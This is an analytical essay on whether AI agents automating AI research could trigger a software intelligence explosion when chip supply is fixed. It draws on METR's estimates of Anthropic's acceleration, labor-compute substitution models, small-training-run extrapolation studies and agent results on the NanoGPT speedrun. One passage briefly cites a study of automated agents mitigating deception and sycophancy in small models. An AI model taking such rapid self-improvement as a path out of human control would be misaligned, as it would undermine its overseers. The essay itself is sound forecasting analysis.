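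Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR saw further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people with access to the internal data found it hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

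If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress sped up greatly within about a year. That would be strong evidence against the idea that automated labor takes years to have any effect on research. How far it supports a software intelligence explosion depends on how much Anthropic's supply of chips changed over the same period.

### Progress with a growing stock of chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to add compute for experiments. He uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes each researcher twice as productive, a company whose progress follows this equation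 would want twice as much research compute to test the additional ideas. AI then accounts for only 55% of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% makes AI itself responsible for 44% of the acceleration.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much higher prices, and that it moved them into research. I don't know whether it did, and the public figures aren't enough to tell. But Tadepalli's objection matters if the number of chips is fixed. In his equation, doubling both labor and research compute doubles the pace of software progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by only about 46%.

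Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much labor has increased. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through software would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and experimental compute matter equally. Under this assumption, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must have increased four- to ninefold. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra settles on about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

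A lower value of σ fits about as well as the value of 1 that Cotra's calculation assumes, so this agreement is not good evidence that σ is 1. With twelve times the labor and fixed research compute, Davidson's formula gives a pace 3.5 times as fast for ρ = 0 and 2.6 times as fast for ρ = −0.4. The lower figure is within Cotra's range of two to three, though both would fall if ideas became harder to find, and staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If AI had only doubled labor, the two figures would be 1.41 and 1.38, a difference too small to measure with any capability index.

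Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is also only weak evidence for an explosion. The finding concerns a company that can keep adding chips, and even at ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labor leaves progress well short of the ceiling, so a bottleneck might not be visible yet.

### What replacing compute would look like in the accounts

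OpenAI's reallocation of chips to coding inference doesn't establish that labor is already replacing experiments, because the compute available for experiments may have grown at the same time. Suppose coding inference rose from 0.2% to 20% of research compute over the six months. If total research compute had stayed the same, experiments would have lost about a fifth of their chips, and any speed-up in progress would be strong evidence that labor was replacing them. But if OpenAI's research compute grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which grows 3.3-fold a year, it grew about 1.8-fold in that time, and experiments ended up with around 45% more compute than before.

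A better test would follow the logic of Whitfill and Wu's regression. AI has made research labor much cheaper. If labor and compute are substitutes, a company should spend a growing share of its research budget on labor, including salaries and the chips that run automated researchers. If they are complements, labor's share should shrink, because the company needs more experiments to make use of the cheap labor.

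Suppose a company spends $40 million on salaries and $60 million on experiments. A year later, it spends $40 million on salaries, $10 million on running AI researchers and $100 million on experiments. Its use of AI has soared, but labor's share of spending, counting AI researchers as labor, has fallen from 40% to 33%. That would suggest labor and experiments are complements. If it had instead spent $60 million on running AI researchers, labor's share would have risen to 50%, which would suggest they are substitutes. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is consistent with both.

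Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI models. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report three things, including compute allocation. If other companies followed and reported salaries as well, that could fill part of the gap. Spending shares could still mislead for a while, since a company might buy more experiments only because it hadn't yet worked out how to do without them.

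The most direct approach would be an experiment inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying research teams' labor and compute, possibly using AI labor instead of human labor to save money. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The experiment could also measure the adaptation period if teams kept their new mix of labor and compute for six months or more. A team with ten times the labor and no extra chips might achieve little in its first week. If it was still achieving little after six months, Davidson's "days or weeks" for adaptation would look badly wrong. Sceptics would have to explain why an elasticity from manufacturing should apply to AI research if the team's results instead improved steadily over the first month.

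## Experiments on whether small training runs can replace large ones

A team with ten times the labor and no extra chips would probably start by trying to learn more from smaller training runs. Researchers with few chips already work this way, and several groups have measured how often small runs lead to the right choice for a large one.

### How a laboratory extrapolates

The basic tool is a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The curve usually has the form

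$$L = E + aC^{-\alpha}$$

L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A laboratory estimates *a* and α by training several small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses E = 1.9 and gets *a* = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss. A run of 10¹⁶ operations gives a loss of 4.7, and a run of 10¹⁷ gives 4.2. A laboratory that trained nothing larger could use the curve to predict a loss of 2.7 for a run of 10²² operations, which is 100,000 times larger than its largest run.

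To choose between two methods, the laboratory fits a curve to each and picks the one whose curve is lower at the size it cares about. Testing both at only one small size and assuming the winner stays ahead takes less compute, but this fails if the curves cross.

Extrapolation works best when the outcome is loss and researchers already understand the training recipe. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a model with 67 billion parameters whose developers accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether performance is similarly predictable in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Smaller runs did predict the results of stable recipes, though different recipes level off at different levels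 of performance. Small runs can be uninformative about other outcomes. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points to benchmarks on which models do no better than chance until their training compute is large.

Small training runs can't show on their own that a rule for extrapolating from them is right. For example, a laboratory with a limited amount of text has to decide how many times to repeat it in training. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 gave the lower loss, by 0.139, at 80 million parameters. Whether the order reverses depends on how much each option's loss changes between the two sizes. Measuring the smaller model more precisely doesn't reveal that, and neither would having many automated researchers study its results.

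AI researchers have already made an expensive mistake of this kind. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. With 1,000 times the compute, their rule makes the model about 155 times larger and the data only 6.5 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow equally, by about 32 times each, and used this finding to train a model called Chinchilla. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, following the old rule required about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ operations, and 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²².

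The correction took two years. Later researchers blamed the error on the small size of the original models, but also on two flaws in the method, which left some parameters out of the count and used a warm-up phase of constant length. Careful automated researchers might have caught both flaws without any large runs.

Checking takes time even when it is done perfectly. If a company's largest training run occupies all of its chips for 100 days, a check that uses 1% as much compute takes ten days on a tenth of the chips. Checks that build on one another also have to run in sequence. The company could finish each check in about a day by using every chip, but it would have to stop all other work on them.

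### How often small runs pick the winner

The largest public test of such choices is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained 1,050 models, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 "data recipes", collections of text that differ in their sources and filtering. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters. Rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

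A billion-parameter model in this experiment takes about 44 times as much compute as a 150-million-parameter one. For the price of one comparison at full size, a laboratory could therefore make 44 small ones. It would get about 35 right and 9 wrong, a net gain of 26 good choices instead of one. This crude measure probably undervalues small runs, because it counts each mistake as heavily as each success, and mistakes are likeliest when two recipes are nearly equal. (In the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, this is the kind of gain that raises the extrapolation factor *x*.)

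Magnusson and colleagues also tested eight ways of fitting scaling laws, but none did better than simple ranking for the same compute. It helped much more to measure the probability a small model gave to the correct answer, rather than count its correct answers. On several benchmarks, this let them predict the winner more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the full-size model's compute. Two of these were coding benchmarks on which predictions from small models had been little better than guesses. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

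The experiments took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly a month on 1,100 of them, but anyone can now test a new extrapolation rule on the stored results with very little compute. This is a clear case of thought replacing compute, and an AI company could do the same with its own records. Testing an extrapolation rule takes much less compute than testing an algorithm, because thousands of rules can share one set of large runs. With only 25 recipes, though, some of those rules would succeed by luck, so the company would still need fresh runs to check the best ones.

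Researchers who use small models to compare data sets normally train them all with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network's weights. The engineers who train the large model then tune the learning rate to the chosen data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that this difference can make the comparison misleading. In one test, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which of two data sets looked better.

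The reason can be seen in a single training step, which reduces the loss by roughly *g*η − *h*η² at learning rate η. Here *g* measures how well the data point the model in the right direction, and *h* measures how quickly larger steps stop helping. Suppose *g* is 10 and *h* is 20 for one data set, and *g* is 9 and *h* is 10 for another. At η = 0.01 the first reduces the loss more, by 0.098 against 0.089. At η = 0.2 the second does, by 1.4 against 1.2. When the learning rate is very small, the reduction depends mainly on *g*, which is a better guide to how the data will perform in a large, well-tuned model.

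Wang and colleagues therefore recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller than usual for these tests. They ranked 23 data recipes with both small and large models. The rank correlation between the two orderings, which is 1 when they match, was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. The new procedure needs no larger models, but showing that it worked took more than 20,000 training runs, and the largest models had only 1 billion parameters.

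Small runs can also correctly identify a better method but exaggerate its advantage. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, and AdamW has long been the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ten alternatives. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. However, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) concludes that the same family of optimizers keeps its advantage if researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow. If so, the small runs were a fair guide, and the advantage shrank in the larger runs because they were badly tuned.

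Wen and colleagues also found that stopping experiments early, one of the quickest ways to save compute, can lead researchers to choose the wrong optimizer, because two optimizers can switch rank late in training as the learning rate falls. When Magnusson and colleagues compared data recipes, however, unfinished runs were as informative as finished runs that had used the same compute. A laboratory would have to learn separately for each kind of decision when it is safe to stop early.

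All of these "large" models are tiny by an AI company's standards. The biggest runs in DataDecide used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the largest current runs at around 10²⁶, more than 100,000 times as many. An 80% hit rate over a 44-fold gap may not hold over a gap that large. But a company's small runs can also be much larger than the ones in these experiments. A run with a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶ run would still use more than 100 times as much as DataDecide's largest, so the company may learn little from failures in models with 35 million parameters.

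### Improvements that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older kind of network called an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations that the team didn't test still left the total below 100.

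The team then trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased, with a scaling exponent α of 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold each time its compute rises tenfold. To match the transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute in the smallest comparison, 29 times as much in a larger one, and an estimated 77 times as much at the scale of 2017.

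All the improvements together give a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to the compute of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that, and both are worth more in larger runs. The remaining 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate could come from better data, innovations the team left out, or errors in the extrapolation.

A laboratory that relied on small runs could evaluate most improvements to the transformer since 2017, because they are worth about the same at every size the team tested. But these improvements have little combined effect, and small runs understate the value of the few changes that mattered most.

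Small runs can still detect an improvement even when they understate it. The transformer was already well ahead in the smallest runs, and comparing a few small sizes was enough to show that its lead was growing. A method that starts behind and overtakes later would be much harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example.

Their result is an extrapolation from small runs. The largest transformer they trained took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure is for a run about 60,000 times larger. If they change the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total of 3,360 falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. A laboratory with only these runs could be confident that transformers were better, but it couldn't estimate how much better to within a factor of several.

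If much of the measured progress came from growing compute, software may improve more slowly on fixed chips. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Starting from the slower rate, progress would have to speed up about 18-fold, rather than 10-fold, to meet Davidson's definition of an explosion. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor would no longer be enough to achieve that. Nearly all of the progress at 10¹⁸ operations came from one change, the switch to transformers, so the rate since then would be even slower.

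### Two explanations for the same history

One explanation for why algorithms have helped large runs more is that good algorithms need scale, as in the formula C = min(A, T) × T from Cunningham and colleagues. The example below shows how long that formula can match the usual assumption, C = A × T.

| Situation | T | A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Present | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
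| Future, chips keep growing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Future, chips fixed | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Later, chips still fixed | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

As long as algorithms and compute grow together, we can't tell from the historical record which formula is right. Their predictions differ only when the supply of chips stops growing. Even under the second formula, further work on algorithms would be useful later if the company got more chips. With ten times as many, capability would rise a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, because the algorithms to use them would already exist.

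The actual limit must be weaker than this, since the transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny training runs. But it could still slow an intelligence explosion considerably.

The other explanation is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing, and would search differently if that growth stopped. A paper on data filtering, cited by Forethought, fits this explanation. It found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A company that expects its compute to keep growing would eventually drop filtering, while one with a fixed supply might keep it and try to improve it. The methods companies use today may therefore not be representative of those that work with a fixed supply of chips.

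The transformer fits less well. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogs the compute used to develop past innovations, estimates that the original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. The inventors evidently didn't need huge runs to find the transformer. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute could probably still have found it, but they would have benefited less from it.

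Forethought also suggests that each increase in compute may reveal algorithms that nobody could have noticed before, which would make an explosion more likely. If compute stopped growing at a very high level, automated researchers might have a large and mostly unexplored set of algorithms to study, and past progress at 10¹⁸ operations would be a poor guide to what they would find.

### How long a redirected search might take

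The best indication of speed is progress towards a fixed, modest goal. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, not far below the usual estimate of threefold for language models in general. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain comes from the switch away from LSTMs. The gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in small runs nearly stopped after 2017, though some of the improvements surely came from companies' research for much larger models.

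At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years. With a thousandfold increase in labor, automated researchers would work 4.9 times as fast as people do now if methods are rigid, and would need about six months. If methods are flexible, they would work 31.6 times as fast and need about one month, though a few ten-day checks could easily double that. A redirected search therefore looks more likely to take months than Davidson's "days or weeks", unless most of the methods already exist and the researchers only have to identify them.

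Some of them probably do exist. Peter Barnett's catalog covers 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. A quarter required almost no training compute at all, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody has to train a large model to find out whether the result is as good. (Some of these still need many chips for a short test.)

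These figures cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an innovation holds up at scale. The compute used for the innovations that needed training runs also rose about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips became cheaper. Researchers may have needed larger experiments, or they may have run them because more compute was available. Peter Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments, give up on bad ones sooner and look for innovations that need less compute.

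Academic laboratories have worked under such a shortage for years and still get useful results. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight older chips in three days. Wen and colleagues, at Stanford, compared optimizers on the equivalent of about 12 H100s. They showed that earlier researchers had often compared new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW, and that tuning a single setting in one common baseline could double its speed. Several teams had claimed their optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW, but none of the optimizers tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW.

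Automated researchers could prevent many such errors, because careful tuning of small models takes a lot of labor but not much compute. Academics mostly can't find out whether an improvement still works at the scale companies care about. Wen and colleagues note that few developers of large models have adopted the new optimizers, with the notable exception of Kimi K2, which uses a version of one called Muon.

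A university group is still only a rough model of a company with a fixed supply of chips. It has few researchers as well as few chips, and it may prefer ideas that would impress people with larger models over ideas that make the best use of its own models. A company in a takeoff would have strong reason to look for methods that suit its chips, and it would have enough of them to test the most promising methods in large runs.

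## Tests of AI agents doing AI research

Researchers can already test, on a small scale, whether automated researchers would find methods that suit a fixed stock of chips. They can give an AI agent a small model and a fixed set of chips, and ask it to make training more efficient. An agent is a language model that works through a long task on its own, writing code and running experiments.

Most public tests of this kind use the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants have to reach a fixed loss on eight H100 chips, and the shortest training time wins. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 records.

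This history supports Davidson's argument that better algorithms get more experiments out of the same chips. Because the target never changed, every improvement also shortened later experiments, and contestants can now do about 30 runs in the time one used to take. But AI companies keep raising their target, so sceptics count experiments near the frontier instead.

Contestants also took many of their techniques from existing research. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by where the idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, techniques that contestants adapted by a factor of 3, and ideas they invented by a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas account for only about a seventh of the gain. The rest depends on research that other people had already done,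 often using chips that the speedrun doesn't count.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested models in 2025 and found that they struggled to reproduce known improvements, even with detailed hints. By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR's April analysis rated none of the four records as a deep idea, but they looked much like a random sample of recent human records.

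### What an agent achieves with $10,000

In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring agents by their *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent would achieve the same improvement as human researchers. The agent is the better value only on smaller budgets.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them. They remembered spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion to estimate the hours behind every record. Its estimates were lower than the contestants', so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

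The effort needed for a given speedup hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contestants said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition were improving enough to compensate. If this pattern held for AI research in general, any growth in research effort would accelerate progress. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

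METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for experiments. Training times vary enough from run to run to make a useless change look good, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have found no improvements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

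At these amounts, the agents stopped being better value than people, but they didn't necessarily stop improving. The two older models leveled off early, while the newer ones were still improving after several thousand dollars. They improved by roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, so each further dollar bought less improvement.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, so it is more useful for ranking models than as a dollar amount. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, but $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

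A laboratory short of chips would care more about what the agents spent the money on. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which would be $7,000 to $9,000 of a full budget. METR equates the resulting gain with one or two human contributions. One of the contestants had spent about $3,000 on chips for 18 records, or less than $170 each, and often worked on a single chip. METR quotes a contestant who said that ideas were the bottleneck.

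The agents were therefore using chips in place of thought, the reverse of what a software intelligence explosion requires. METR attributes this to its own setup, which kept all 32 chips available throughout. An agent with a strict limit on experiments might use them much more carefully, but METR did not test this.

### Why more agents may add little

A laboratory that runs an agent twice might not get twice the gain, even if the agent is better value than a person for the first $1,000. The *apple-picking model*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, explains why. In the model, agents pick apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches, while people pick more slowly but can also reach the high ones. The agent is the better choice while low apples remain, but a second agent sent to the same tree finds most of them gone.

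Suppose the easy-to-find improvements are worth 1.2% in total, an agent finds half of what remains for every $1,000 spent, and people find 0.4% for the same money. After $1,000, the agent has found 0.6% and people have found 0.4%, but by $3,000 people have overtaken it, with 1.2% to its 1.05%. The totals are equal at about $2,450, which is the expenditure horizon. Spending another $2,450 on agents would add less than 0.2%.

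Using the model, METR predicts that earlier human work on a problem will not change how agents compare with people, but that earlier work by agents will make later agents look worse. The 78th record already included some improvements by agents, so the measured horizons may be a little too short.

In a takeoff, a thousand copies of the same model would have the same reach. They could use up the easy improvements within days and then contribute little until their reach increased. If increasing it requires a better model, adaptation can't happen faster than training that model, which needs chips. Agents that could extend their reach by organizing their work differently might adapt much sooner. In the example, doubling the reach to 2.4% raises the horizon from $2,450 to about $5,900.

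The evidence for the model is mixed. METR says agents' progress typically follows the curve the model predicts, steep at first and then much flatter. But a strict limit on reach would make progress stop, and the newer AI models' progress only slowed. The kinds of ideas the agents had fit the model better. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by changing a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the two best AI models' ideas were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other AI models. In one of the exceptions, GPT-5.5 studied the timings in its own training logs and rebuilt the code that feeds data to the chips, the change the maintainer liked best.

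### How much further newer models get

The newest models in METR's July tests were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the tests did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The best evidence on these three models comes from Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and tools for AI agents. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs across 18 models. Each run used eight H200 chips and lasted up to about eight days.

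Prime Intellect used another version of the speedrun, where the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows five models' results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Experiments | Days |
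|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

The 24-hour column is close to a test at fixed compute, because every model had the same chips for the same time. Fable 5 removed 280 steps in the first day, about 2.5 times as many as the 110 removed by Opus 4.8. Progress per experiment also varied widely. Opus 5 removed 370 steps with 292 experiments, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed 248 with 963. In terms of Jones's model, a better researcher seems to raise *b*, the output from each unit of compute.

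The comparison isn't fully controlled. Each row is a model's best run, the models used different agent software, and some experiments may have been longer than others. Newer models' training data may also include other contestants' solutions. METR found this problem when it started agents from a much older record and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs.

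An earlier test gives a rough idea of how quickly the compute needed has fallen. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used about 14,000 chip-hours over two weeks in May 2026, with a best result of 2,930 steps. Opus 5 later reached 2,920 steps in 2.9 days on eight chips, or about 560 chip-hours. If the rules were the same, the compute used fell 25-fold. Some of the reduction may come from ideas that contestants published between the two tests, and the May figure covers all sessions of both agents.

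Researchers get a smaller gain when they work alongside the AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Random assignment makes this comparison cleaner than the speedrun results, but the pilot measured savings in human hours, not chips.

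Together, these results suggest that the expenditure horizon has increased since July, though none of them gives its new value in dollars. They are stronger evidence for the benefit of better AI researchers than for the benefit of more of them, since ten copies of Opus 4.8 on the same eight chips would not necessarily have matched one copy of Fable 5.

### Using a method and changing it

All the speedrun agents worked within a method that people had designed. The target was fixed, the measurement was reliable, and a test took minutes. The agents supplied things to test. Adapting AI research to scarce chips would mean changing the method itself, for example by deciding how small an experiment can be and how to tell whether its result will hold at a larger scale.

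Even within the speedrun, using a known idea is much easier than inventing one. METR estimated in July that people needed about two hours to make a 1% improvement by copying a technique, and roughly eight times as long by devising their own. A lab whose agents quickly applied everything in the published literature could therefore progress very fast for a while without being any better at inventing techniques.

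Some of the strongest evidence that agents can develop their own methods comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This counts against a strict version of the apple-picking model, in which agents can find only improvements that people would consider trivial. But the failures were already well defined and measurable, so the agents could check whether an idea had worked, and their success doesn't show that they could have devised the measurements themselves.

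Designing measurements seems to be harder for AI agents. METR's November update, written up by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covered this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something, so designing one is fairly close to designing a research method.

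Agents are much better at rebuilding the tools they work with. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how Prime Intellect's coding agent directed more than 2,000 other agents to rewrite its own software in another programming language. The job took two weeks and 200 billion tokens. It needed no large training run, and the agents could check each part against the old program. Davidson's "days or weeks" looks realistic for that kind of redesign.

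Better tools don't necessarily produce better research, though. In Prime Intellect's speedrun results, the model Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps using Prime Agent and 2,974 using its developer's own software. With Prime Agent, it used about a sixth as many tokens. After the first 24 hours, the two runs were just ten steps apart. Prime Agent seems to have saved far more labor than compute, but two runs are too few to be sure.

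### Judging ideas without running them

A laboratory with too few chips would benefit most from agents that could tell which ideas were worth testing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it. The samples are too small to show that models got worse, but the results show no sign of the rapid improvement models made on the speedrun.

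A simple model shows how much compute such judgment could save. Suppose the proposals' values and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, and the experts' choices are always correct. The judge reads many proposals and picks one. The table shows how many randomly chosen proposals a laboratory without a judge would have to test, on average, to find one as good.

| Pairs judged correctly | Judge reads 100 proposals | Judge reads 10,000 proposals |
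|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 3 tests | about 5 tests |
| 77% | about 20 tests | about 300 tests |

With a judge who is right 60% of the time, generating a hundred times as many proposals saves only about two more tests. If the judge is right 77% of the time, it saves almost 300. Abundant labor can therefore replace many experiments only if judgment is good. In the earlier example with a million possible techniques, researchers needed to eliminate all but one in ten thousand without a large run, and a judge who is right 60% of the time would fall far short of that.

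Favaro and Clark (2026) report more encouragingly that Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human research decisions 64% of the time, where 50% would mean the model and the people were equally good. This may be compatible with the poor scores on *TASTE*, because someone deciding what to do next in a project usually has logs and earlier results to go on, while someone judging a proposal has only an argument for something nobody has tried. If this explains the difference, agents might manage existing experiments well and stop the bad ones early, but still need many experiments to choose between new directions.

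### Experiments that would measure adaptation

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill have proposed randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. The budgets would have to differ a great deal to distinguish the Cobb-Douglas case from ρ = −0.4. If labor and compute matter equally at the start, researchers with a tenth of the usual compute would progress at 32% of the usual pace in the Cobb-Douglas case and 24% with ρ = −0.4, a difference that noise could easily hide. With a hundredth of the compute, the figures would be 10% and 4%.

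Trammell suggests varying the number of agents instead, with increasingly large groups working on a problem such as NanoGPT for the same length of time. This would separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The experimenter could then improve the tools for coordinating them and see whether groups could grow larger before this happened. If all the groups had the same chips for experiments, the test would also measure how well labor replaces compute. Before any losses from duplicated work, a group of 100 would progress 10 times as fast as a single agent in the Cobb-Douglas case but only 3.9 times as fast with ρ = −0.4.

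Either design can measure the adaptation period only if the experimenter repeats it. Suppose 100 agents progress 3.9 times as fast as one agent in the first week, then get a month to reorganize their work before a second test. If they progress 10 times as fast as one agent in that test, the elasticity has risen from 0.71 to 1, and adaptation took no more than a month.

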